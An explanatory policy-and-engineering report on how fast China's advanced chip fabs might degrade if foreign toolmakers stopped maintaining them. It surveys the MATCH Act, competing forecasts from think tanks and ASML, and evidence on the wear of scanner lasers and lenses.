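# How fast Chinese chip factories would degrade without maintenance from equipment makers

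## What equipment makers do in Chinese fabs, and who may still do it

A fab is a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers. China's most advanced fabs run largely on machines from a handful of foreign companies, chiefly ASML of the Netherlands, Tokyo Electron of Japan, and Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA of the United States. These machines drift out of adjustment and their parts wear out, so the companies that build them also sell ongoing vendor servicing, which includes calibration, repair, spare parts, software updates and technical support. American companies stopped servicing machines in China's advanced fabs in October 2022. Dutch and Japanese companies still do, and a bill before the US Congress, the MATCH Act, would press their governments to restrict it. A service cut-off is a complete end to vendor servicing for machines already installed, including the supply of spare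 parts. How fast Chinese chip output would fall after a cut-off also matters for AI, because the same fabs make the processors that Chinese companies use to train and run AI systems.

### How a fab makes a chip

A fab builds a chip as a stack of patterned layers, repeating a short cycle dozens of times on a wafer 300 millimetres across. A deposition machine lays down a thin film of metal, insulator or semiconductor. Another machine coats the film with a light-sensitive resist, and a lithography machine, or scanner, projects the layer's pattern onto the resist through a mask. Developing the resist uncovers part of the film, and an etching machine removes the uncovered part, usually with a plasma. Measurement machines then check line widths, detect stray particles and measure overlay, the misalignment in nanometres between one printed pattern and the one beneath it. A wafer of advanced processors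 goes through roughly a thousand steps over about three months. A saw then cuts it into dies, the individual chips, several of which may go into one AI accelerator.

The scanner sets the limit on how fine the pattern can be. In a single exposure the smallest half-pitch it can print (half the distance from one line to the next) is

R = k₁ · λ / NA

where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA is the numerical aperture, a measure of how wide a cone of light the lens can focus, and k₁ is a process factor that cannot go below 0.25 for dense lines. The most advanced scanners China can buy are immersion scanners, deep-ultraviolet machines that print through a layer of water. Their wavelength is 193 nm and the water raises NA to 1.35. The theoretical limit is therefore 0.25 × 193 / 1.35, or about 36 nm, which means one line every 72 nm. Fabs in practice stay closer to 80.

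That is too coarse for the 7 nm-class process, which China uses for its most advanced mass-produced chips. ("7 nm" is a label that no longer matches any dimension on the chip.) The finest metal lines repeat about every 40 nm, and parts of the transistors are even closer together. Extreme-ultraviolet scanners, which use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm, can print such lines in one exposure, but the Dutch government has never let ASML sell one to China.

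Chinese fabs get around the limit by multipatterning, which means printing one layer in several exposures. In the simplest version, the fab prints and etches every second line, coats the wafer again, and prints the lines in between. In another, it prints coarse lines, deposits a film on their sides, and etches the original lines away, leaving two lines in place of each original. Further exposures then cut the lines to length. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that backs the MATCH Act, says Chinese chipmakers import hundreds of older deep-ultraviolet machines and use them this way to make advanced processors.

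Multipatterning makes a fab more dependent on the condition of its machines. Each extra exposure takes scanner time, and the extra films and etches add work for the other machines. Overlay also matters more. The gaps between lines are only about 20 nm wide, and if the second set of lines lands 3 nm to one side, the gap on that side of each line shrinks by 3 nm and the gap on the other side grows by the same amount. A scanner with that error might still work well for older, coarser chips.

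### Kinds of vendor servicing

If equipment makers stopped servicing a fab, it could replace some kinds of service within weeks but might need years to replace others. Discussions of a cut-off often leave out this difference.

| Kind of servicing | Typical work | Can the fab do it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Routine maintenance | Cleaning chambers, changing filters and seals, scheduled checks | Yes, with trained staff |
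| Calibration | Correcting focus, overlay, dose and temperature; realigning a machine after a major repair | Daily corrections, yes; full realignment often needs the vendor's instruments and software |
| Consumables | Laser gases, chamber linings, rings and other parts that wear out on a schedule | It can fit them but must buy them |
| Critical modules | Laser chambers, wafer stages, lens assemblies | It can swap one if it holds a spare; it cannot make one |
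| Software and remote diagnosis | Updates, fault analysis by specialists who compare many machines | Mostly no |

A critical module is a part that the machine cannot run without and the fab cannot make itself. In practice, critical modules can be hard to distinguish from consumables. A laser chamber, for example, wears out on a fairly predictable schedule, like a consumable, but very few companies can build one for an immersion scanner.

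Field service engineers, the technicians who maintain a vendor's machines inside a customer's fab, do much of the daily work. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, which draws on conversations with people in government and the industry, describes full-time ASML and Tokyo Electron staff at the fabs who do preventive maintenance, calibrate the machines and swap parts. Most of them are Chinese, and both companies hire locally. Vendors also commonly use subcontractors, and specialists fly in from the Netherlands or elsewhere for certain jobs. If the companies withdrew, most of these engineers would still live in China, and the fabs could hire them.

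ChinaTalk concludes from this that a shortage of parts would hurt China more than a shortage of labour. That seems right for the top rows of the table, but less so for the bottom one. An engineer who leaves ASML keeps years of experience but loses access to its diagnostic software and to colleagues in Veldhoven, its home town, who have seen the same fault on many other machines. It is hard to judge from outside how much of that knowledge an engineer can take to a new job.

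### Three meanings of "degrade"

Predictions that Chinese fabs would "degrade" without servicing can refer to three different quantities. Availability, or uptime, is the share of time a machine is fit to process wafers. Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work. The third is simply the number of finished wafers. They are connected:

working dies per month = finished wafers × dies per wafer × yield

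and, where scanners are the bottleneck,

finished wafers = scanners × hours × availability × wafers per hour ÷ exposures per wafer

In an illustrative example with round numbers, a fab has ten immersion scanners, each able to expose 200 wafers an hour, and makes a chip that needs 40 immersion exposures. At 90% availability over a 720-hour month, it finishes 32,400 wafers. If availability falls to 72%, it finishes 25,920, a fifth fewer. If yield also falls from 50% to 40%, the output of working dies drops by another fifth, for a total loss of 36%. One forecaster could describe this same decline as an 18-point fall in availability, another as a 10-point fall in yield, and a third as the loss of more than a third of production.

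Managers can also trade availability for yield. When a scanner drifts, a fab can stop it more often for adjustment, which lowers availability, or keep it running and accept more dead chips. If measurement catches a badly aligned exposure before etching, the fab can strip the resist and print the layer again, which takes scanner time but loses no chips. Lower availability does not always mean fewer wafers, because a machine with spare capacity can stand idle for longer without delaying production, and a fab can reserve its best scanners for the most demanding layers and move the worse ones to coarse layers. Because a wafer spends about three months in the fab, a sudden problem in the early steps may not affect the number of finished wafers until the following quarter.

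Yield also depends on die size, and AI chips are large. In the simplest model, with random defects at a density D per square centimetre, the yield of a die of area S is e^(−DS). With 0.2 defects per square centimetre, a 1 cm² phone chip yields 82% and a 6 cm² AI die 30%. If the defect density doubles, the phone chip still yields 67%, but the AI die only 9%. In practice, chipmakers reduce this loss by switching off faulty sections of a die and selling the rest, and the model does not cover overlay errors, which are not random defects. Still, the fall in a fab's average yield can greatly understate the fall for AI chips.

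### Who may service what in December 2026

On 7 October 2022, the US Commerce Department issued a rule that requires a licence to ship American equipment and parts to Chinese fabs making advanced chips. It also bars "US persons", meaning citizens, permanent residents and American companies, from supporting production there without a licence. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA withdrew their engineers, but the fabs kept running.

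Dutch and Japanese export controls have focused on sales of new machines. According to ChinaTalk, both governments let their companies service equipment in Chinese fabs, even machines they would no longer allow to be sold there. So ASML and Tokyo Electron can work on lithography, deposition and etching machines in fabs known to make advanced chips.

ASML was still servicing machines in China in 2026, according to ChinaTalk, although press reports in August 2024 said the Dutch government was preparing not to renew some of the company's licences to service machines and supply spare parts there when they expired at the end of that year. The continued servicing doesn't show whether the government renewed, narrowed or replaced those licences. The licences do show that Dutch officials already have legal power over at least part of this work and could use it without any American law.

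Equipment makers have revenue at stake in China. Chinese customers account for about a fifth of ASML's net revenue, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). ChinaTalk puts the revenue from servicing machines in China at up to 25% of a company's income. ASML's share cannot be that high if IO+'s figure is correct, because that figure covers all of ASML's Chinese business.

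### What the MATCH Act would do

Members of both chambers of Congress introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act in April 2026. The bill would set a deadline for American officials to persuade the governments of supplier countries to adopt controls equivalent to those of the United States. If a government missed the deadline, the Commerce Department would have to extend American controls to that country's machines. It would do so mainly through the foreign direct product rule, under which Washington claims authority over goods made abroad with American technology or components.

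Accounts of the bill's servicing provisions disagree, partly because they describe different versions. The House bill, as first introduced in the U.S. Congress, would have had allies require licences for servicing at "covered facilities", with a policy of denial. The Senate bill in the same Congress also had a policy of denying such licences. *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, a summary from the House sponsor's office, lists the companies whose fabs count as covered: the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, the contract chipmakers SMIC and Hua Hong, and Huawei.

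The House Foreign Affairs Committee then approved a rewritten version by 36 votes to 8 on 22 April, according to the legislation-tracking site BillTrack50. The new text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), has two layers.

One layer would require a licence to service almost any foreign machine in "key" facilities. These include any Chinese-owned fab in China that makes advanced chips, as well as the fabs of companies listed in an earlier defence act. ChinaTalk identifies these companies as SMIC, CXMT and YMTC. The other layer would require a licence to service "chokepoint" equipment anywhere in China, except in existing foreign-owned fabs. Chokepoint equipment means machines and components that China cannot make in volume at comparable quality. The text defines a minimum list of this equipment by export-classification numbers,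 and the list appears to cover immersion scanners generally.

The bill's text supports both the reading that it covers all immersion scanners and the reading that it covers only certain facilities. The countrywide requirement is easy to miss because it appears in the definition of "countrywide controls", near the end of the bill, while the operative clauses mention servicing only at key facilities. The dispute makes little difference for 7 nm-class production, since the fabs involved fall under both the countrywide and the facility-specific requirements.

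The April revision softened the rules on servicing. The operative clauses no longer contain an explicit policy of denial and now require only a licence. But the agencies must also certify to Congress each year that they review applications to service machines at key facilities under "the same standard" as exports, which is a presumption of denial. A reporting duty is weaker than a direct instruction to licensing officers, so an administration that wanted to approve some servicing would have room to argue for it. The text has no presumption against servicing outside the key facilities.

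The bill would restrict spare parts more tightly than labour. Its definition of servicing includes installation, calibration, repair, software updates, training and troubleshooting, "whether in-person or remote", but does not mention the supply of parts, which are exports when they cross the border. Where an ally has not adopted the controls, the Commerce Department would have to prohibit exports of nearly all foreign items to key facilities. A licensed visit by an ASML engineer would be of limited use without parts to fit. ChinaTalk finds the bill too vague to settle whether Cymer, which ASML owns, and Japan's Gigaphoton could keep delivering lasers for scanners. The House text looks clearer for key facilities, and it names deep-ultraviolet light sources and lasers among the components that officials must consider as chokepoints, though it is uncertain how strictly an administration would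 enforce it.

The House committee's version also changed the deadline to 240 days, with a single extension of up to 60 more. Most accounts, including Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*, give the 150 days from the bill as introduced, and Office of Sen. Ricketts' *MATCH Act Discussion Draft* (2026) has the same figure. If the president signed the bill on December 31, 2026, the 150-day deadline would fall at the end of May 2027, and the 240-day deadline in late August, or late October if fully extended. Chinese fabs could use those months to buy parts. The committee's version would also expire five years after enactment.

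### The defence bill and the Dutch objection

The Act's best chance of passing in 2026 is as part of the annual defence authorisation bill. In June, Baumgartner filed an amendment in the U.S. House that keeps the committee's milder wording, which requires a licence for servicing at key facilities. By late August, the Senate's version of the defence bill included the measure and two other chip-control bills (Chalfant, 2026, *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs*). American Compass, a conservative policy group, and two other groups urged House leaders to keep all three measures in the final text.

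By 8 December that was in doubt, with a vote on the defence bill expected around the middle of the month. IO+ reported that Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, said the MATCH Act was too broad, needed amendment and might be delayed until 2027. He still expected enough support for continued limits on exports of advanced chip technology to China.

The Dutch government's opposition to the Act has grown. It formally rejected the bill in November, citing sovereignty and economic risk (IO+, *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls*, 2026), and told Politico that the bill's reach over ASML was unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). A week later the cabinet said the Netherlands would not have the law dictated to it (Nieuws.nl, *Kabinet over Match Act*, 2026). Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise"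 shortly before a summit on 2 December, according to the Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online (*U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction*, 2026), and the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, has also objected. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerdsma, planned talks in Washington on 9 and 10 December to try to block the bill.

The objection is to Washington making the decision, and doesn't rule out the Dutch government imposing limits of its own. If the Act passed and the Dutch still refused, ASML would face conflicting pressure from two governments. A precedent from 1982, recounted by ChinaTalk, is discouraging for Washington. The Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline, European governments told the companies to carry on, and Reagan withdrew the sanctions within months. ASML is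 more vulnerable to American pressure than the pipeline builders were, because its scanners contain American components that Washington could cut off. In job advertisements for service engineers in China, ASML already warns applicants that the work involves technology under US export rules.

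## Forecasts by analysts, former officials and ASML

Some supporters of a service cut-off expect it to cripple China's advanced fabs within about a year. Christophe Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, expects other technicians to take over the work almost immediately. Other forecasters predict decline but don't say when. Most of these people either want the cut-off or would lose money from it, and few explain how they reached their conclusions. None gives a figure for availability, yield or wafer output, so the forecasts are hard to convert into a number of chips.

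### Decline without a date

According to Fortune (2024), the Biden administration was urging the Dutch government in April 2024 to stop its companies from servicing sensitive equipment that Chinese chipmakers had bought before Dutch export controls took effect that January. Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, expected a slow decline. PC Gamer's *The US seeks not just to block China's access* quotes him as saying that a cut-off would "inexorably degrade" the equipment, and that chipmakers would fight "a sort of rearguard action" to keep it running as long as possible. He didn't estimate how long they could keep it running.

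PC Gamer identified Triolo as a senior associate at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank. He also works for DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, a consultancy that advises companies on China, so some of his clients may have a stake in the outcome. More than two years later, Liu (2026) reported in *China's DUV progress not the biggest threat to ASML, analysts say* that Chinese rivals did not endanger ASML's dominance unless the United States stepped in. The article apparently drew on Triolo's views.

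Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who worked on export controls at the White House and the State Department, went further in *Protecting the Foundation* (McGuire, 2025), written testimony to a House subcommittee dated 20 November. He wrote that without ASML's servicing, China "likely could not continue to operate" its deep-ultraviolet machines. He gave no time span or source for this claim, although he footnoted many others. Later in the testimony he wrote, more mildly, that limits on servicing would "likely cause" China's advanced production capability to degrade. Without such limits, he thought China might keep its 7 nm-class production going for the foreseeable future.

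McGuire was asking Congress to extend a policy he had helped develop. He may also have seen assessments while in government that he couldn't cite in public, so the missing footnote doesn't mean he was guessing.

McGuire's testimony also suggests that a cut-off in maintenance could slow a fab's improvement even if no machine failed, a loss the other forecasts leave out. Allied companies kept staff on site at SMIC and Huawei fabs after the Americans left. He credits allied machines and maintenance with helping fabs such as SMIC South, which has China's largest 7 nm-class production line, to keep operating, add capacity and improve yields. He doesn't separate the effect of maintenance from that of new machines, though, and the new machines may explain most of the growth.

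Banks and research firms have said little about how fast the factories would degrade. According to Investing.com's *Can the MATCH Act trap China's semiconductor ambitions?*, the investment research firm Bernstein thinks the bill could freeze maintenance and repairs at SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Hua Hong and Huawei, in effect capping China's advanced capacity. A cap would not necessarily mean a decline, since capacity that has stopped growing might still hold steady for years.

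AllMind, a financial site that carries the Bernstein summary, adds its own forecast that the larger damage would come over 6 to 18 months, as uptime and yields suffer. This range is easy to mistake for Bernstein's. AllMind doesn't explain how it arrived at the range, and it wrote the analysis mainly to advise people trading shares in equipment makers. It also suggests that China may already have enough machines and spare parts to "muddle through" for longer than expected on older chips.

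### Forecasts of about a year

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made one of the firmest forecasts with a timeframe. In *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production*, published on 19 December 2025, Michelle Nie, Autumn Dorsey and Janet Egan wrote that ending ASML's regular maintenance would "significantly degrade" China's fleet of immersion scanners "in just a year". They thought the machines might last as long as 30 years with ASML's help. They were arguing that the US government should get its allies to stop the servicing, and they noted that it could act alone if the allies refused.

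The forecast depends on the stated premise that only ASML can provide the specialised maintenance immersion scanners need. If that is true, some decline after a year without ASML is almost certain. If Chinese technicians can do much of the work, the decline may take far longer than a year.

CNAS gives no source for the one-year figure and doesn't define significant degradation. The term might cover a fall in machine availability from 90% to 80%, or half the machines standing idle. People looking at the same fab a year after a cut-off could therefore disagree about whether the forecast had been right.

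In mid-2026 ChinaTalk reported a more drastic forecast from "some experts", who thought that the machines ASML and Tokyo Electron maintain in Chinese fabs would all be "inoperable" within a year and would stay that way. This forecast covers etching and deposition machines as well as scanners, and it predicts that they would stop working, not just degrade.

ChinaTalk includes this forecast in its case for the MATCH Act, but its own view is milder. It argues that fabs in China "will not screech to a halt", because the local engineers would still be there and Chinese or unauthorised suppliers could make some of the parts. It considers scanners harder to replace than other machines. Chinese etching and deposition equipment is at or near the level that advanced chips need, though perhaps slower and too scarce to replace whole fleets quickly. China has no comparable substitute for ASML's scanners,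 and ChinaTalk thinks that if they did stop, advanced chipmaking in China might end for some years. On the supply of parts, it concludes that "no one has an understanding of how it will play out".

Tom's Hardware had published a similar forecast in August 2024, when some of ASML's Dutch servicing licences were close to expiring. In *Dutch government to ban ASML from servicing installed wafer tools in China*, Anton Shilov wrote that without maintenance and new spare parts the scanners "may become inoperable by 2025", and that SMIC might then lose its 7 nm- and 5 nm-class production in the coming year. Shilov cited Bloomberg for the licences but gave no source for how long the scanners would last.

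Shilov's forecast remains untested, even though SMIC went on making 7 nm-class chips, because it described what would happen if maintenance and parts stopped, and they didn't. In November 2025 McGuire testified that allied companies were still on site at SMIC and Huawei, and a month later CNAS wrote that ASML was servicing machines in China.

By 2024, ASML already faced some limits on servicing its machines in China. Peter Wennink, then its chief executive, said that it could not use American content when servicing a limited number of systems there, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML claims US ban on servicing China chipmaking tools will not hurt*. He said it could install and service everything else it had sold. These limits were much narrower than the complete loss of maintenance and parts that Shilov considered.

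The figures from CNAS, ChinaTalk and Tom's Hardware may have three separate origins or only one. None can be traced to an independent source, because none of the three names a person who made the estimate or describes a scanner that failed on that schedule after losing service. ChinaTalk's experts may be people its author interviewed or people who had read CNAS. Tom's Hardware published more than a year before CNAS, so it can't have taken the figure from there, but the idea may already have been circulating in Washington or the industry.

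The one-year figure could still be right. The people who know most about the condition of Chinese scanners work for ASML or Chinese fabs and have little freedom to publish what they know. An engineer talking privately to a think tank might have good reasons for estimating a year. But without knowing those reasons, nobody else can tell whether the estimate assumes no spare parts in stock, a lack of trained staff, or machines running at full capacity throughout.

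### The six-month service interval

Several authors argue for a cut-off on the grounds that ASML's machines need maintenance about every six months. In *The Lithography Loophole* (April 2026), Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres of the American Enterprise Institute, another Washington think tank, use this figure to argue that China's scanners could keep running indefinitely if ASML continued to service them. They too recommend that the United States and its allies restrict servicing, but they do not estimate how fast the fleet would decline without it.

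The American Enterprise Institute's figure appears to come from CNAS, which had published it four months earlier in similar words. CNAS attributes it to a single unnamed "semiconductor manufacturing expert". CNAS says that only ASML can provide the maintenance, whereas the American Enterprise Institute says that ASML "often" provides it, which allows for other providers.

*Export controls effectively constrain China's advance in microchip production*, an older brief (2023) from the Danish Institute for International Studies, gives the same interval. It says that equipment for 14 nm-class and more advanced processes typically needs servicing "at least every six months". Its author interviewed industry experts in China but doesn't attribute this sentence to any of them. The brief is also about chipmaking equipment in general, while CNAS's expert was talking about ASML. The six-month figure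 therefore has at most two independent origins, and it may be a rule of thumb that many people in the industry repeat.

DIIS had less to gain from the claim than the American think tanks. It supported the controls then in force but opposed extending them to older kinds of chips. It mentioned servicing mainly to explain why China couldn't evade the controls by smuggling machines, since a smuggled machine would still need regular maintenance.

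The six-month interval also fits poorly with ChinaTalk's description of vendor maintenance as "an involved and constant process". Both accounts can be true if ASML's staff do small jobs every day and a larger scheduled service twice a year, but then the six-month figure covers only part of the maintenance a fab would lose.

Even if the figure is exactly right, a scanner wouldn't necessarily fail after six or twelve months without service. An unplanned stop in a fab is expensive, so vendors choose an interval short enough that very few machines break down before the next visit. A typical machine would therefore last much longer than the interval.

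How much shorter depends on how the machine wears. Engineers often model this with the Weibull distribution:

share of machines stopped after t months = 1 − e^(−(t/η)^k)

Here η sets the length of a typical lifetime and k sets how steeply the risk of failure rises with age. An old machine is no more likely to fail tomorrow than a new one if k is 1, while machines tend to fail at around the same age if k is high. Suppose, for illustration, that ASML chose six months because 2% of unserviced machines would stop working in that time, and that nobody repairs or adjusts anything after a cut-off.

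| Pattern of failure | Stopped after 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random (k = 1) | 2% | 4% | 8% |
| Gradual wear (k = 3) | 2% | 15% | 73% |
| Sharp wear-out (k = 5) | 2% | 48% | Almost 100% |

All of these patterns are consistent with the same six-month interval. With sharp wear-out, nearly half the fleet has stopped after a year, and CNAS's forecast looks about right. With random failures, almost all the scanners are still running, but a vendor would have little reason to replace parts on a schedule. A real scanner contains parts of every kind, and how long it keeps running depends on the ones that wear out soonest and are hardest to replace.

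The model overstates the decline in one respect, because it assumes that nobody does any maintenance. Fab staff can clean, adjust and replace many parts themselves, as long as they have spares. The model also misses some of the damage, because it counts a scanner as healthy even if it has drifted out of alignment, which can spoil chips for weeks without stopping the machine.

CNAS may have reached its one-year figure by counting two missed services. Missing two services is a reason to expect more trouble, but estimating how much requires knowing which parts the engineers normally replace, how those parts age, and whether the fab has spares.

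### ASML's argument for staying

Fouquet gave a very different forecast in November 2026, in a conversation with Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, at an event held by the American news outlet Semafor. 王 (2026) gave a detailed account on the Shanghai news site Guancha, titled *就算我们切断维护服务，中国晶圆厂仍能正常运转* ("Even if we cut off maintenance, Chinese fabs can still run normally"). Guancha printed his remarks in Chinese, so English versions translated back from that account may differ from the words he used.

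Fouquet said he could guarantee that as soon as ASML stopped servicing the machines, someone else would take over under another brand. As evidence, he said that some of ASML's peers had already stopped servicing their machines, and the fabs that owned them were still running normally. He didn't name the peers, but he probably meant the American toolmakers that withdrew in October 2022.

In his view, leaving would mainly cause ASML to lose control of its machines. Part of this control is knowing the machines' condition, which ASML learns by maintaining them. Fouquet had made a similar point two years earlier in an interview with the Dutch newspaper NRC. According to TrendForce's *U.S. EUV Export Ban* (2024), he said ASML wanted to keep servicing its machines in China so that Chinese companies would not maintain them independently and perhaps leak sensitive information.

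The rest of the control comes from dependence, because a fab that can rely on ASML has less reason to train its own specialists or pay a Chinese company to copy parts. In 快科技's *ASML总裁急了* (2026), a report by a Chinese technology news site, Fouquet compares export controls to leaving someone in a desert, where the person will start a vegetable garden sooner if their food is cut off. 快科技's *ASML CEO当众泼冷水* (2026) adds that fabs that had learned to maintain the machines themselves would keep that ability even if the policy later changed. If so, Washington could use a cut-off only once, since lifting it would not restore the old dependence.

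ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October that the MATCH Act would speed up China's development of competing technology, according to Zhang (2026), in *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*, published by the state-run Global Times. *Lithography War*, by @lithos_graphein (2026), develops the same idea at length. The writer is anonymous and claims 30 years of experience in lithography. ChinaTalk appears to have published the same person, under the name Lithos Graphien, in *Lithography*, and said the contributor has decades of industry experience.

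@lithos_graphein estimates that 350 of these scanners are in operation, a fleet worth more than $25 billion. If ASML had to stop supporting them, a Chinese toolmaker, Shanghai Aishengna, could service the machines and take them apart. It could also collect machine data that even the fabs can't see today. ASML uses this data to improve its designs, so a Chinese company that had it could in time build its own immersion scanner. @lithos_graphein gives no definite forecast of how well the 350 machines would run in the meantime, but evidently doesn't expect the whole fleet to stop working within a year, since collecting the data depends on many of them running for a long time.

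Fouquet would have a commercial reason to oppose a cut-off whatever he expected it to do to Chinese fabs. China supplied 33% of ASML's revenue in 2025, 快科技 reports, against about a fifth now. Maintenance, parts and software bring in steadier income than sales of new machines, and servicing and upgrades earned the company €5.62 billion worldwide in 2023, according to Tom's Hardware. But Fouquet also knows more about the machines than anyone in the think tanks, and his company has the service records.

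His forecast is as vague as CNAS's. A fab can "run normally" if it is open and shipping wafers, even while its scanners spend twice as long under repair. "Another brand" also doesn't specify who would do the work. 快科技 suggests Nikon, Canon and Chinese companies. Canon doesn't make immersion scanners, and although Nikon does, it is Japanese, and the MATCH Act is meant to bind Japanese companies too. That leaves Chinese companies, which could hire experienced engineers but would still need lasers, stages and lenses.

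Chipmakers pay ASML billions of euros a year for service, which is a reason to doubt that a replacement team could do the work equally well. Some of that money pays for upgrades, and some reflects ASML's position as the only supplier of certain parts and software. A Chinese fab would lose access to all of these.

The control that ASML describes also hasn't stopped SMIC from expanding production of 7 nm-class chips for Huawei, which is what worries Washington. ASML's engineers were working in SMIC's fabs during that expansion, but knowing a scanner's condition doesn't limit what its owner prints with it. Unless somebody is prepared to use Fouquet's kind of control, it does little to limit China's supply of AI chips over the next few years, though it may matter a great deal to whether China has its own equivalent of ASML in ten years.

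CNAS disputes even the long-term part. It argues that China has been trying to build its own chip industry for more than a decade and that new restrictions would not change that goal. A cut-off might slow the effort, because China has a limited number of first-rate lithography engineers, and those busy maintaining old scanners can't also design new ones. @lithos_graphein expects that repair work to teach Chinese engineers how to build a scanner. Both effects seem plausible. Diverting engineers would probably matter more in the first year or two, when machines need urgent attention, and the learning more after that.

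### How far the forecasts disagree

Some of these forecasts can be reconciled. Triolo's forecast of a rearguard action and Fouquet's forecast of another brand could both describe the same fab, where former ASML employees keep the scanners running, but slightly less well each quarter. Bernstein's forecast of a cap could describe that fab's owner, which would no longer be able to expand. But Fouquet's forecast conflicts with those of the experts who expect every machine to be inoperable within a year. They disagree about whether anyone other than ASML can get the parts and do the work needed to keep a scanner running.

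| Who and when | What degrades | How fast | Stated basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIIS, 2023 | No forecast of decline; advanced equipment needs regular service | Service at least every six months | None for this figure |
| Triolo, April 2024, in PC Gamer | Capabilities of serviced equipment | "Inexorably"; no time span | His own judgement |
| Tom's Hardware, August 2024 | Advanced ASML scanners become inoperable | "By 2025", if maintenance and parts stopped | None for the date |
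| McGuire, November 2025 | China's ability to operate deep-ultraviolet machines | No time span | None given; government experience |
| CNAS, December 2025 | Immersion scanner fleet, "significantly" | One year | None for the year; one unnamed expert for the six-month interval |
| American Enterprise Institute, April 2026 | No rate of decline; the fleet lasts indefinitely with service | Service about every six months | Apparently CNAS |
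| Bernstein, 2026, in Investing.com's summary | Growth of advanced capacity | No time span | Reading of the MATCH Act |
| AllMind, 2026, on the same page | Uptime and yields | 6 to 18 months | None |
| Experts cited by ChinaTalk, mid-2026 | All machines that ASML and Tokyo Electron service | Inoperable within a year | Unnamed experts |
| ChinaTalk's own view, mid-2026 | Some decline, mainly from lack of parts | No sudden halt; no time span | Conversations with officials and industry; local engineers and suppliers |
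| Fouquet, November 2026, in 王 | ASML's control; fabs keep running | Others take over at once | Fabs that lost other makers' service |
| @lithos_graphein, November 2026 | Western control of lithography technology | No time span | 30 years in lithography |

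## Engineering evidence on how chipmaking machines wear and drift

The forecasters say little about which parts of a machine would fail first. Laser companies publish lifetimes for some parts, and patents and technical papers explain how others fail. All of these documents concern machines in normal service. A patent is good evidence that a part can fail in a certain way but poor evidence of how often it does, because applicants describe a problem in order to promote a remedy.

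### The laser

An immersion scanner gets its light from an excimer laser, a separate unit that can fire about 6,000 pulses a second. The laser has two chambers, each containing two long metal electrodes and a gas that includes argon and fluorine. For each pulse, roughly 20,000 volts drive a discharge through the gas between the electrodes. The first chamber produces a weak pulse, which a line-narrowing module restricts to a very narrow band of wavelengths, and the second amplifies it.

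The discharge gradually wears out the chamber. The patent application *Method of and apparatus for extending electrode life in a laser chamber* (2021) explains that the electrodes erode, so the gap between them widens and the discharge spreads out. The owner can measure this wear by the voltage needed to keep the pulse energy constant. *Maintenance strategy control system and monitoring method for gas discharge lasers*, a 1990s patent by Das and Stephenson for the American laser maker Cymer, explains that fluorine also reacts with the electrodes and chamber walls to form a metal fluoride dust, which damages the windows. The band of wavelengths broadens and the pulse energy becomes erratic. A broader band blurs the printed pattern because the scanner's lens focuses different wavelengths at slightly different heights. If the energy strays too far from its target, the controller shuts the laser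 down.

Laser makers measure the life of parts in billions of pulses. Cymer (2017) said that its immersion lasers had needed service every 30 billion pulses, which a busy fab reached in 7 to 8 months, and that a redesigned chamber extended the interval to 40 billion. Cymer (2020) announced a chamber that would let busy fabs run for about a year between scheduled services. Its Japanese rival, Gigaphoton, also made its parts last longer. *Next-generation ArF laser technologies for multiple-patterning immersion lithography supporting leading edge processes* (2018) gives a lifetime of 70 billion pulses for the chamber, up from 60 billion, and 110 billion for the line-narrowing module.

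Cymer's older schedule implies that a busy fab uses about 4 billion pulses a month. The other figures convert to months at the same pace:

| Part or interval | Pulses | Time in a busy fab |
|---|---|---|
| Cymer service interval before 2017 | 30 billion | 7 to 8 months |
| Cymer interval with the 2017 chamber | 40 billion | 9 to 11 months |
| Gigaphoton chamber, 2018 | 70 billion | 16 to 19 months |
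| Gigaphoton line-narrowing module, 2018 | 110 billion | 26 to 29 months |

The two companies' figures aren't directly comparable, because Cymer gives the time between services and Gigaphoton gives the life of a part. It also isn't public which lasers Chinese fabs own. Cymer offered its 2017 chamber only to customers of its OnPulse service programme, so some older lasers may still be on the shorter schedule. That schedule is close to the six-month interval that CNAS and others quote, and may be the source of it.

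A laser can often keep firing after its service date. Cymer replaces several parts in one visit to avoid stopping the scanner repeatedly, so some of them probably come out with life left. The software that Das and Stephenson describe estimates when each part will be due:

time remaining = (pulse limit − pulses fired) ÷ average pulse rate

The owner of that laser could set it either to stop at the limit or to keep running with repeated warnings. If newer lasers allow the same choice, a fab short of chambers could run its existing ones past the limit and use the poorer beam for coarse layers. The fab could also make a chamber last longer by printing fewer wafers.

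Lasers would be at different points in this cycle when service was cut off. If each laser needs service every 12 months and the dates are spread evenly through the year, a twelfth of the lasers would come due each month, and half within six months. @lithos_graphein estimates that 350 immersion scanners are in operation, which would mean about 29 laser services a month.

ASML engineers usually install the replacement parts, according to ChinaTalk. Cymer is based in San Diego, so its modules may already need a US licence, and it is unclear how many still reach China's advanced fabs.

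### The projection lens

The lens is likely to outlast the laser's parts by years. A typical lens has 20 to 30 elements, mostly made of fused silica, a very pure glass. In *Compaction and rarefaction affect photolithography system lifetimes*, Algots, Steinbrecher and colleagues (2005), from Cymer and the scanner maker Nikon, tested how 193 nm light changes this glass. They built a test station, fired more than 80 billion pulses with it, and measured the samples every 2.5 billion pulses. The light can pack the glass more tightly (compaction), which raises its refractive index, or expand it (rarefaction), which lowers the index. Either change can eventually spoil the image.

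Compaction follows a power law:

change in refractive index ∝ (N × I² ÷ τ)^b

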